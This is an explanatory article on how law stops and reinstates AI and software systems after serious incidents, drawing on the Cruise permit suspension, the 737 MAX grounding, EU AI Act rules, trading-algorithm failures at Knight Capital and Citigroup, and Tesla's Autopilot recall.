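# Legal regimes for suspending and reinstating AI systems after serious incidents

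## How the law takes a system out of use and lets it back

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes serious harm, an authority, a court or the firm behind it may take it out of use. The law of suspension and reinstatement covers that step and the later decision on whether the system may run again. Much of this law predates AI. It developed for aircraft, cars, medical devices and stock exchanges, and now applies to the software inside them. More recently, lawmakers have begun to add rules written for AI.

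On 24 October 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. Three weeks earlier, a collision had left a pedestrian in San Francisco seriously injured, according to the broadcaster KQED. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the DMV would decide separately whether to let the cars back, and only after Cruise had met a set of requirements "to the department's satisfaction".

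Rules written for AI address stopping a system more often than returning it to service. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the forty settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Perez left out laws governing older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. Those laws may contain return rules, and anyone looking for a worked-out procedure has to start with them.

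Perez also studied how often AI systems are stopped in practice, using 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models sorted the entries independently, and Perez resolved their disagreements by a fixed procedure. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents, and 972 of those involved no stop. These figures may understate how often systems are stopped, because stops that prevent harm seldom get into the database and withdrawals after the harm was complete did not count. In the other 241 incidents, a built-in cut-off stopped the system in 32 cases, and companies, agencies, courts or infrastructure providers stopped it in 209. Most stops therefore depended on a decision by someone with the power to stop the system, and the law strongly influences who has that power.

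### Five measures and one hospital program

Statutes use overlapping names for the measures that apply to a system, and an imaginary case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a firm sells a triage program to forty hospitals. The program uses vital signs to rank people arriving in the emergency department by urgency. It ranks several patients with sepsis (a runaway response to infection) too low, and one dies. The firm is the provider, the body that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. Each hospital is a deployer, a body that uses the system in its own work. The death is a serious incident, an event grave enough to trigger legal duties, though each statute sets its own threshold.

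A stop order is any binding measure that takes the program out of use or off the market, whatever the statute calls it. One form is *suspension*, a temporary ban on operating or offering the program. The hospitals go back to sorting patients by hand, but the program may later return to use. Another is *revocation*, which is possible only where the law requires permission to operate or offer the program. It cancels that permission, so the firm has to apply again as a new applicant would.

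*Withdrawal* cuts off further supply. If forty hospitals have a program when it is withdrawn, no other hospital can buy it, but those forty may go on using it. In a *recall*, the firm takes back, repairs or disables the program at those forty hospitals. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall along similar lines. US law on vehicles and medical devices also counts a software update as a recall, so a "recalled" system may never stop running. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to AI incidents, likewise separates limits on use from limits on market presence. Its example of a market limit is the 2020 announcement by a group of technology companies that they would not sell facial recognition to police. A moratorium on sales does not by itself stop police from using software they already have.

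*Corrective action is* the change a firm makes to remove the fault or the breach of law. Here the firm might retrain the program on more sepsis cases, or have it refer every patient with a fever to a nurse. Corrective action can accompany a stop order or take the place of one.

A stop can be partial. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, list restrictions that developers of advanced models can impose: blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone can call the model, removing capabilities, ruling out certain uses, and shutting the model down completely. A regulator could bar the triage program for suspected infections and leave it running for broken bones. Partial stops are attractive because a department that has come to depend on the program may sort patients worse for a while without it. For the same reason, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to define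 fallback options for their customers before anything goes wrong.

### From the trigger to the return

Every regime has to deal with five steps, whether or not its authors wrote rules for each of them:

1. A trigger, such as an accident, a complaint or a test result, brings the danger to light.
2. A stop order takes the system out of use or off the market.
3. The firm makes a correction.
4. Someone produces evidence that the correction works.
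5. The firm, an authority or a court makes the return decision.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, went through all five, and Perez finds nothing comparable in AI governance. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March, days after the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. The correction included new software and training, and the evidence came from a regulatory review and a new certification. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, twenty months after imposing it, on condition that each aircraft undergo a list of changes "before further flight". It had grounded the fleet on preliminary evidence but required proof that the risk was gone before allowing the aircraft to return, though it did not wait for the accident investigation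 to finish.

Regimes differ most in how they answer four questions:

- Who may stop the system?
- At what threshold of harm or suspicion?
- Who decides that it may return?
- On what evidence?

Korean law sets a clear threshold for an emergency shutdown but is loose about who can order one. The head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that this power would work in an actual emergency, because it is spread across the whole government with no dedicated institution behind it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require suspension, recall or reassessment after a serious incident. Under many other instruments, the regulated firm itself judges whether the threshold has been crossed, which makes the threshold much weaker than it looks on paper.

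One body can order a ban and another can end it, even if nothing has been repaired. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The court found that the department had not justified a ban on all deepwater drilling; it did not have to find that the drilling was safe. The department then issued a second order to the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not defy the first ruling.

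### Permission in advance and policing afterwards

The outcome of the drilling case depended on who had to prove what. For AI systems, who must prove what depends largely on whether the law requires permission before a system is used or relies on policing afterwards.

Where the law requires permission in advance, a firm must show that its system is safe before operating it, and must keep the authority satisfied to continue. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes such a scheme for AI, in which a firm gains the right to market a system only after testing, analysis and threat modelling (working out how the system could cause harm). Where the law relies on policing afterwards, a firm can start without permission, and the authority must show danger or a breach of the rules before it can intervene. *Article 79* of the EU AI Act works this way. A market surveillance authority, the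 national body that checks products on the EU market, evaluates a system when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. If it finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it orders correction, withdrawal or recall.

The difference matters most when a firm wants to bring a system back. Where the triage program needs a permit, it stays off until the firm has persuaded the regulator. If nobody can tell whether the retrained version catches sepsis, the hospitals go on sorting by hand. Where the authority polices systems only after they are in use, the program may run unless the authority can justify stopping it, so doubt helps the firm. In practice the two regimes differ less than this, because an order stays in force until it expires or someone lifts it, and a firm that wants it lifted will bring evidence whatever the formal burden. But Article 79 contains no procedure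 for return, so the firm can't learn from it how much evidence would be enough. Permit regimes can also shift the burden midway. The DMV needed grounds to suspend Cruise, and Cruise then had to satisfy the DMV.

The main argument for putting the burden on the developer is that, where damage may be irreversible, the party causing the threat may know the most about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* case. The argument also applies well to reinstating a system, since the developer knows what it changed.

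But a firm that holds the information can also choose what to disclose. A safety case is a structured argument by which a developer tries to show that its system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists several drawbacks, including that review is subjective, that inadequate cases might sometimes pass, and that regulators may develop less expertise of their own. Perez observes that aviation and rail regulators rely just as heavily on company knowledge, but have built institutions to scrutinize it. AI regulators mostly have not, and placing the burden of proof on the firm achieves little if nobody can test its evidence.

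Licensing remains a proposal in the United States for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and serve as parts of many products. *Certified Safe* (2024) records that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, supported it before the US Senate. The June 2026 executive order on AI states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

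### What a stop order can reach

The effect of a stop order on software depends on who holds the copies, whereas an inspector can lock away a faulty infusion pump.

The triage program may run on the firm's own servers, with the hospitals sending in data over the internet. The firm can then switch it off for all forty hospitals or only some of them, and switch it back on the same way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do, including monitoring use, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. This is the easiest case for a regulator, but the stop can still be incomplete. If the model drives an agent, a program that acts through other software, instructions already issued may still go through, as Perez points out, and shutting the model down does not reverse a payment or a change to a record.

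The firm may instead install the program on computers in each hospital, much as a carmaker installs software in cars. It can then repair or disable those copies remotely if the computers are connected and it built in a way to update them. If some hospitals update late, the faulty and corrected versions will be in use at the same time, so "the system" that an authority has stopped or cleared will exist in more than one version.

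The firm may instead publish the *model weights* for anyone to download. These are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model without the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that released weights "cannot be recalled". Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take their copies down, but this hinders casual users more than determined ones. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. An authority can therefore order a withdrawal but can expect little from a recall. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their scheme because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A stop order can still bind a user the authority can identify, such as a hospital, which remains subject to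 its regulator when it runs downloaded weights.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit, among other things, systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. One of its recitals, the explanatory clauses before the binding text, calls for providers to respond to misuse with corrective measures that are reasonable given their distribution strategy, and mentions open-source releases. This allowance is realistic, but it may also mean that a developer who gives up control of a model owes less correction afterwards.

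While a firm still controls a model's weights, an authority can order it to delete the model rather than just switch it off, which leaves nothing to reinstate. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company that had trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent, to delete any models developed with that data. The order relies on a sworn statement from the company because outsiders cannot easily confirm that every copy is gone.

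A reinstated system has usually been changed since it was suspended. Replacing a part in a car leaves the rest of the car the same, but retraining the triage program to catch sepsis can also change how it ranks patients who never had sepsis. Before Anthropic restored access to two suspended models in the summer of 2026, it trained a new classifier, a filter that blocked the known way around their safeguards. Test results from before a suspension may therefore not apply to the version being reinstated. The EU AI Act calls a larger change a "substantial modification" if the provider's initial assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Smaller changes can matter too. Whoever decides whether to reinstate the triage program needs to know that the new version catches sepsis and still ranks heart attacks as well as the old one did.

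## Stopping and restarting trading algorithms

Financial markets have detailed rules for stopping software, and those rules usually let the firm that runs it decide whether to restart it. A trading algorithm is a program that sets at least part of an instruction to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, explains the EU's broad definition in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). By that definition, a firm is trading algorithmically if a program chose the price, even when a person approves each instruction before it goes out, but not if the program only alerts a trader to an opportunity. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

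The same stopping rules apply to those of these programs that use machine learning and those that follow fixed rules. Here, "order" on its own means an instruction to buy or sell, as it does among traders. "Stop order" keeps its earlier legal meaning, although traders use the phrase for a kind of trade.

### Why the first stop has to be automatic

Knight Capital was a US broker responsible for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

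Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. It had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors, due to start that day. The new code reused a flag, a setting that switches a function on. The same flag had previously activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.

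Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders after customers' purchases and sales were complete. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

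Knight had several chances to stop sooner. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The main monitoring tool did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

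Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technologists looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, they reverted to the earlier version, a common remedy for a bad update, by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse because the flag then activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too.

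The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute SMARS stayed connected. People can't diagnose a fault while money is being lost that fast, so the first stop has to work before anyone knows the cause.

### From the firm's own limits to the regulator

MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, gives the power to stop algorithmic trading to the firms that do it (Article 17), exchanges (Article 48) and national regulators (Article 69). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the details for firms, and its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers trading venues, meaning exchanges and similar platforms. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the markets. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010 and brought its first enforcement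 action under it against Knight (SEC, 2013).

**Pre-trade limits.** These checks run before an order leaves the firm. Article 15 of the EU regulation for firms requires automatic blocks on orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and on excessive numbers of messages. It also requires a throttle that disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times. The US rule requires brokers to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. Knight broke this part of the rule because its thresholds could not block anything. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of the small orders against the customer's original order, so that an algorithm caught in a loop cannot exceed it. Such a check in SMARS would have caught Power Peg.

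Trading limits are less effective when traders can easily override them. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order and created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times as much. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of this but let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. The legal information service Better Regulation notes in its summary of the FCA's findings that the trader had been able to override the pop-up warnings.

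ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks and soft blocks. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, directly or by slicing the order into smaller pieces. A soft block warns the trader, who may then go ahead. EU firms must have hard blocks, and by this standard Citigroup's pop-ups were only soft ones. The damage was limited because Citigroup had chosen an algorithm that would spread the sale over the rest of the day, so a person had time to notice the mistake after less than 1% of the shares had been sold.

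The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 for failures in its systems and controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33,880,000. The second fine was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of one of the authority's advisers. Both fines came two years after the sale and were for weaknesses dating back to April 2018.

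If an order gets past the limits, the firm must be able to cancel it. Article 12 of the EU regulation for firms requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at any or all venues. The firm therefore has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality themselves or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

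Cancelling open orders does not undo completed trades, so it would not have reversed any of Knight's 4 million. It also may not stop the algorithm from sending new orders, so Article 14 separately requires arrangements for shutting the algorithm down and managing the positions it leaves behind. A firm that suddenly leaves a market may leave others with no one to trade with, and the regulation requires firms to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading.

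A firm must keep the power to stop its trading algorithms even when it buys the software from a supplier. ESMA expects outsourcing contracts to let the firm suspend or terminate algorithmic trading without the supplier's consent.

An exchange can step in when a firm does not. Under Article 18 of the regulation for venues, it must be able to suspend the access of a member firm or an individual trader, either on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator or a body that guarantees the member's trades. It must also be able to cancel a member's open orders after such a suspension, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the member asks because its own systems can't cancel them. In exceptional cases, an exchange may also cancel completed trades. These powers cover only the exchange's own systems, however, and SMARS was sending orders to several venues at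 once.

**Trading halts.** A halt stops everyone from trading a share, whichever program moved the price. The current text of Article 48 (EUR-Lex) requires exchanges to be able to halt or constrain trading in an emergency or after a significant price movement in a short period. An exchange that is important to a share's liquidity must notify regulators when it halts trading in that share. The regulators then decide whether other venues should also halt trading until the original market resumes.

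In the United States, the limit up-limit down mechanism sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5% either side for the shares of large companies. If the best price on offer stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index usually stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

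Trading halts protect other investors from a runaway price and give people time to respond. But they also stop traders whose software works, and the faulty program may still be running when trading resumes. In April 2025 ESMA proposed new EU rules on halts. Markets Media reported that the rules were intended to streamline how venues set their circuit breakers and what they tell the public. The 2017 regulation remains in force.

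Article 69 of MiFID II lets national regulators require "the temporary or permanent cessation of any practice or conduct" that they consider contrary to the rules. This is the nearest equivalent in trading law to the stop orders that other regulators use against AI systems. It depends on a suspected breach rather than on harm. No regulator could realistically have used it within the 45 minutes of the Knight incident. Under a 2024 amendment, if prices move so sharply that trading becomes disorderly and an exchange fails to halt it, regulators can take measures themselves, including suspending trading in the affected share. *Directive 2024/790* (EU Monitor, 2024) lists a national deadline of 29 September 2025 for the amendment.

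### How an algorithm gets back into the market

Who may restart trading depends on who stopped it:

| What stopped trading | Who decides on the return | What the EU rules require first |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's throttle disabled the system | A designated member of the firm's staff | No specific evidence |
| The firm shut down its own algorithm | The firm | Review, testing and internal approval if it makes a substantial change |
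| A venue suspended the firm's access | The venue | Whatever the venue's own policy requires |
| An exchange halted a share | The exchange, by a set procedure | No finding about the cause |
| A regulator ordered a practice to stop | The regulator, or a court on appeal | No standard of proof in Article 69 |

A throttle has the simplest restart rule. Once it disables a system, the system stays off until a designated staff member switches it back on. That person need not be independent of the trading desk or know why the limit tripped. ESMA's guidance makes a careless restart harder. Under it, firms should retest their limits after any event suggesting that the limits may not be working as designed, and should involve risk management and compliance staff in changing a hard block.

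If the firm makes a material change to the algorithm, Article 11 of the regulation for firms requires a person chosen by senior management to review the change before it goes live, in as much depth as its size warrants. Article 5 requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise any new algorithm or substantial update. The firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. But the regulation does not require the reviewer and the approver to be different people, or either of them to work outside the trading desk. The UK kept these approval rules after leaving the EU, and the FCA includes them in its handbook.

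Machine learning makes it harder to know when a change is large enough to need approval. ESMA treats a change as material if it may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules. It says firms should consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations may add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that retrains its model every night could test it each time, or treat each retraining as immaterial and monitor the cumulative change. ESMA's briefing doesn't specify which approach is enough. MiFID II and its regulation for firms do not mention AI, and ESMA notes that the AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. For now, the return of a retrained trading model therefore depends mainly on the general rules for trading algorithms.

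Before an algorithm is approved, the firm must test it on systems separate from those used for live trading. The tests must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working under market stress and that the firm can switch it off when necessary. Before a substantial update, the firm must also run conformance tests, which check that the algorithm communicates properly with the trading venue's systems. The firm runs these on the venue's test facilities, but the venue gives the results only to the firm.

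The venue has an even smaller role in the test for dangerous behaviour. The firm must certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how. The Commission's regulation expressly relieves the venue of any duty to check whether the method was adequate or what the test found. The firm therefore largely decides for itself how much testing is enough to show that a problem has been fixed.

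The algorithm then returns under limits. Article 8 requires the firm to cap in advance the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. The regulation's recitals call for "cautious limits" and closer monitoring at this stage. Such caps give more protection than a staged installation. Knight had introduced its new code server by server over several days, but the retail program did not start until 1 August, so the code probably had no real orders from that program to handle until every server was live. A cap on the number or value of orders would have limited the damage on the first morning.

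A firm that disconnected itself can reconnect without the exchange's permission, provided it has met the testing requirements. If the exchange suspended the firm, the firm needs the exchange to restore its access. Exchanges must publish their suspension policies, but the regulation does not prescribe what a firm must show to be reinstated. Two exchanges could therefore ask for different evidence about the same algorithm, and a firm could be trading on one while still suspended from the other.

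Trading in a halted share can resume without anyone showing that the algorithm behind the price movement is working again, or even identifying it. In the United States, the exchange that lists the share collects orders during the five-minute pause and then holds an auction to set a single price for restarting trading. If the exchange can't find a price within the permitted range, it extends the pause.

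EU law favors a quick return to trading. Venues must have arrangements for resuming trading within about two hours of a disruptive incident, and firms' continuity plans must provide, where appropriate, for "timely resumption" of algorithmic trading. By contrast, the 737 MAX stayed grounded after its crashes until the regulator was satisfied.

### Should firms approve their own restarts?

Speed is the main argument for leaving restarts to the firm. Firms update their algorithms routinely, and a regulator that had to approve each change would either hold up ordinary maintenance or approve most changes without looking closely. Delay can also cause harm, because a firm locked out of the market may be unable to sell shares it bought by mistake, and its customers may be unable to trade.

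Another reason is that the people who wrote an algorithm know it best, and the firm usually has its own money at risk. Knight lost $460 million, while its SEC penalty was $12 million. A fine of that size is unlikely to make a firm careful if the prospect of the larger loss does not.

The incentive is weaker than the loss suggests, because others bear some of the cost. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of trading during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices as a result, though others got better ones. A firm that loses business while its algorithm is off also has a motive to believe the fault is gone.

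Knight's earlier conduct is good evidence that self-review can fail. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC concluded that the firm had limited its responses "to changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Five months after the loss, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification required by the market access rule. The rule called for certifying that the firm's controls complied, but the chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply. Neither the chief executive nor the eight senior employees who signed supporting certifications noticed the difference.

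EU law addresses this conflict of interest by requiring firms to have someone independent of the trader monitor the algorithm in real time alongside the trader, with the power to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent of that desk's traders. This requirement should help a firm stop an algorithm, but it helps less with the restart, because it covers the person who monitors the algorithm and not the person who approves its return.

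The SEC's settlement with Knight required the firm to hire, at its own expense, an independent consultant whom SEC staff did not find unacceptable. The consultant was to examine how Knight developed and installed software, how its capital thresholds blocked orders and how it responded to incidents, then report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. Knight then had to propose a date for carrying out the recommendations, subject to the staff's approval, and could suggest alternatives to any it considered unduly burdensome. The review was serious, but it began more than fourteen months after the incident, and Knight was allowed to trade before it was finished.

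In India, a February 2025 circular on retail investors from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, the national market regulator, required brokers to get an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer before it runs. Orders from each approved algorithm carry an identifier, so the exchange can cut off that algorithm without suspending the whole broker. A broker also needs the exchange's approval to modify an approved algorithm, so it can't change the code to fix a fault and then restart the algorithm on its own authority. The rules are stricter for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see. Their provider must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on each algorithm and register the algorithm again if its logic changes.

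The Indian approach takes the final decision on a repair away from the firm that made it, but it slows updates. It would be hard to apply to a model that retrains every night if each retraining counts as a change of logic. Exchanges also have a conflict of interest, because they earn fees from the trading they approve.

Approval of this kind probably would not have prevented either failure. Knight's new code ran correctly on seven of its eight servers, and the mistake was in the installation, so an exchange that tested the code would probably have passed it. Citigroup's algorithm worked as designed on an order that should never have reached it. In both cases the weak points were the limits around the algorithm and the procedures for handling it. An outside reviewer would have had a better chance of finding them by testing whether the firm's limits blocked orders and whether its staff knew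 when to disconnect, as the SEC's consultant was later asked to do at Knight.

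## Recalling cars for software defects

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a dangerous fault in its software can send a repair to every car without a regulator's approval. The maker must report the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. NHTSA may later investigate whether the repair worked, but it does not approve the car's return to the road. Although a wrong decision can kill someone, the carmaker mostly decides for itself when its software is ready, as firms do with trading algorithms.

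A US vehicle recall obliges the maker to warn owners and remedy the fault free of charge, usually while the cars stay in use.

### From a complaint to a recall

The recall rules are in chapter 301 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* (2022). A safety defect is a fault in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injuries. A maker may have to act before anyone gets hurt. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by owners' foreseeable abuse. Foreseeable abuse matters a lot for driver assistance, where the defect may be that the system makes misuse too easy.

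NHTSA learns of possible defects from complaints, crash reports and the news, and anyone can petition it to investigate. In September 2026 a petitioner sent it three links to videos of Tesla robotaxis allegedly speeding in school zones. The agency then opened a file to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

A full investigation usually has two stages. In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA collects incident reports and questions the maker. If the problem looks serious, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, in which it runs its own tests and compares the vehicles with those of other makers. Either stage can end without a recall. For example, NHTSA ended a four-year-old preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into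 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Most recalls are voluntary, meaning the maker files one before NHTSA orders it to. NHTSA's *49 C.F.R. Part 573* gives the maker five working days to report a safety defect after deciding that one exists. The report covers the vehicles affected, the defect, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy. The maker normally sends letters to owners within 60 days of the report. It chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its depreciated price, and the remedy is free for 15 years after the vehicle's first sale.

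According to the legal summary site PolicyRisk, the maker then files progress reports for eight quarters and three further years. These reports count the vehicles repaired. If the first letters bring in too few vehicles, NHTSA can require a second round under its 1995 recall rule. Such reports were useful when the main difficulty was getting owners to visit a garage. They are less useful for software updates, which can reach nearly the whole fleet in days, because installing an update does not show that the new version behaves better.

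### What NHTSA cannot do quickly

If a maker refuses to act, NHTSA can force a recall, but the procedure is slow. The agency first makes an initial decision that a defect exists. Under section 30118 of the U.S. Code, it must then give the maker the information behind that decision and publish a notice. The maker and others can then argue against the decision. NHTSA can order the maker to notify owners and provide a remedy only after it makes a final decision. The maker can contest the order in court, where the government must prove the defect. While the case is pending, section 30121 allows NHTSA to order a provisional notice telling owners about the alleged defect and the lawsuit.

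Even after a successful recall order, the federal recall statute contains no general power to order vehicles already in use to stop at once. Private owners may keep driving an unrepaired car and may sell it. Dealers may sell a used car with an open recall but may not deliver a new one until the defect is remedied. Rental companies with 35 or more cars must stop renting out recalled ones, generally within 24 hours of the notice. NHTSA and manufacturers sometimes advise owners not to drive a recalled car at all, but this advice is not binding. The Attorney General can ask a court to block sales of new defective vehicles.

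NHTSA also has little say over the remedy before it goes out. Under section 30119 of the U.S. Code, the agency may reject a maker's proposed start date for repairs, but it has no similar power to require its approval of the repair itself. For example, in a letter to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, NHTSA acknowledged a recall over freeway construction zones while the remedy was still "under development". In another letter, on a recall over flooded roads, it reminded Waymo to complete the file by describing the final remedy in an amended report once the company had one.

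NHTSA examines whether a remedy was adequate only later, if at all, through an investigation called a *recall query*. If the remedy falls short, the maker may file a new recall, or NHTSA can hold a hearing and order it to do more. Sometimes the evidence favors the maker. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into steering failures on 2023 Teslas after complaints fell following a software update, the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian, 2026) reported. Tesla had begun sending out that update in October 2023, sixteen months before it filed the recall in February 2025 and the problem officially became a defect.

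### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front. The driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles, and followed it with an engineering analysis in June 2022.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 because there was too little evidence, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died, according to the agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). All 14 died in crashes where the front of the Tesla hit something in its path.

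Many of the drivers had time to react. In 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. NHTSA concluded that the system did much of the driving but too little to keep drivers watching the road.

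NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings from October to December 2023. On 12 December, 28 months after the investigation began, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had built for the US market with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also states that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the vehicles to resolve the investigation.

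The only remedy was a remote software update. Tesla was due to begin installing it on or shortly after the day it filed the report, and cars on the production line had been getting it since 7 December. Tesla did not disable Autopilot while owners waited for the update.

The remedy had five parts:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, so that a driver who overrode the steering by accident would also lose the cruise control and notice the car slowing;
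- stricter attention checks when the car approached traffic lights and similar controls away from highways;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings;
- larger and higher warnings on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y.

On 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a recall query into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons: crashes in updated cars, the agency's preliminary tests, and a part of the remedy that owners had to choose and could reverse. The crashes fell into the same types as before:

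| Type of crash | Before the recall, 2018 to August 2023 | In updated cars, by spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
| Car lost control on a slippery road | 145 | 6 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

We can't tell from these totals whether crashes became rarer, because the second period lasted only a few months and the number of miles driven on the new software is missing. But the mix of crash types is almost unchanged, with frontal crashes making up 45% of both columns. If the remedy had worked much better against one type than another, the proportions should have shifted, although 20 crashes are too few to be sure. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash, because its cars mostly report those that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

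NHTSA's own test gives more direct evidence. When the agency's engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the old and new software began issuing warnings. They also found that drivers could change the single-pull setting while driving. Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new attention checks after installing them, and had released other updates for related crash types without including them in the recall.

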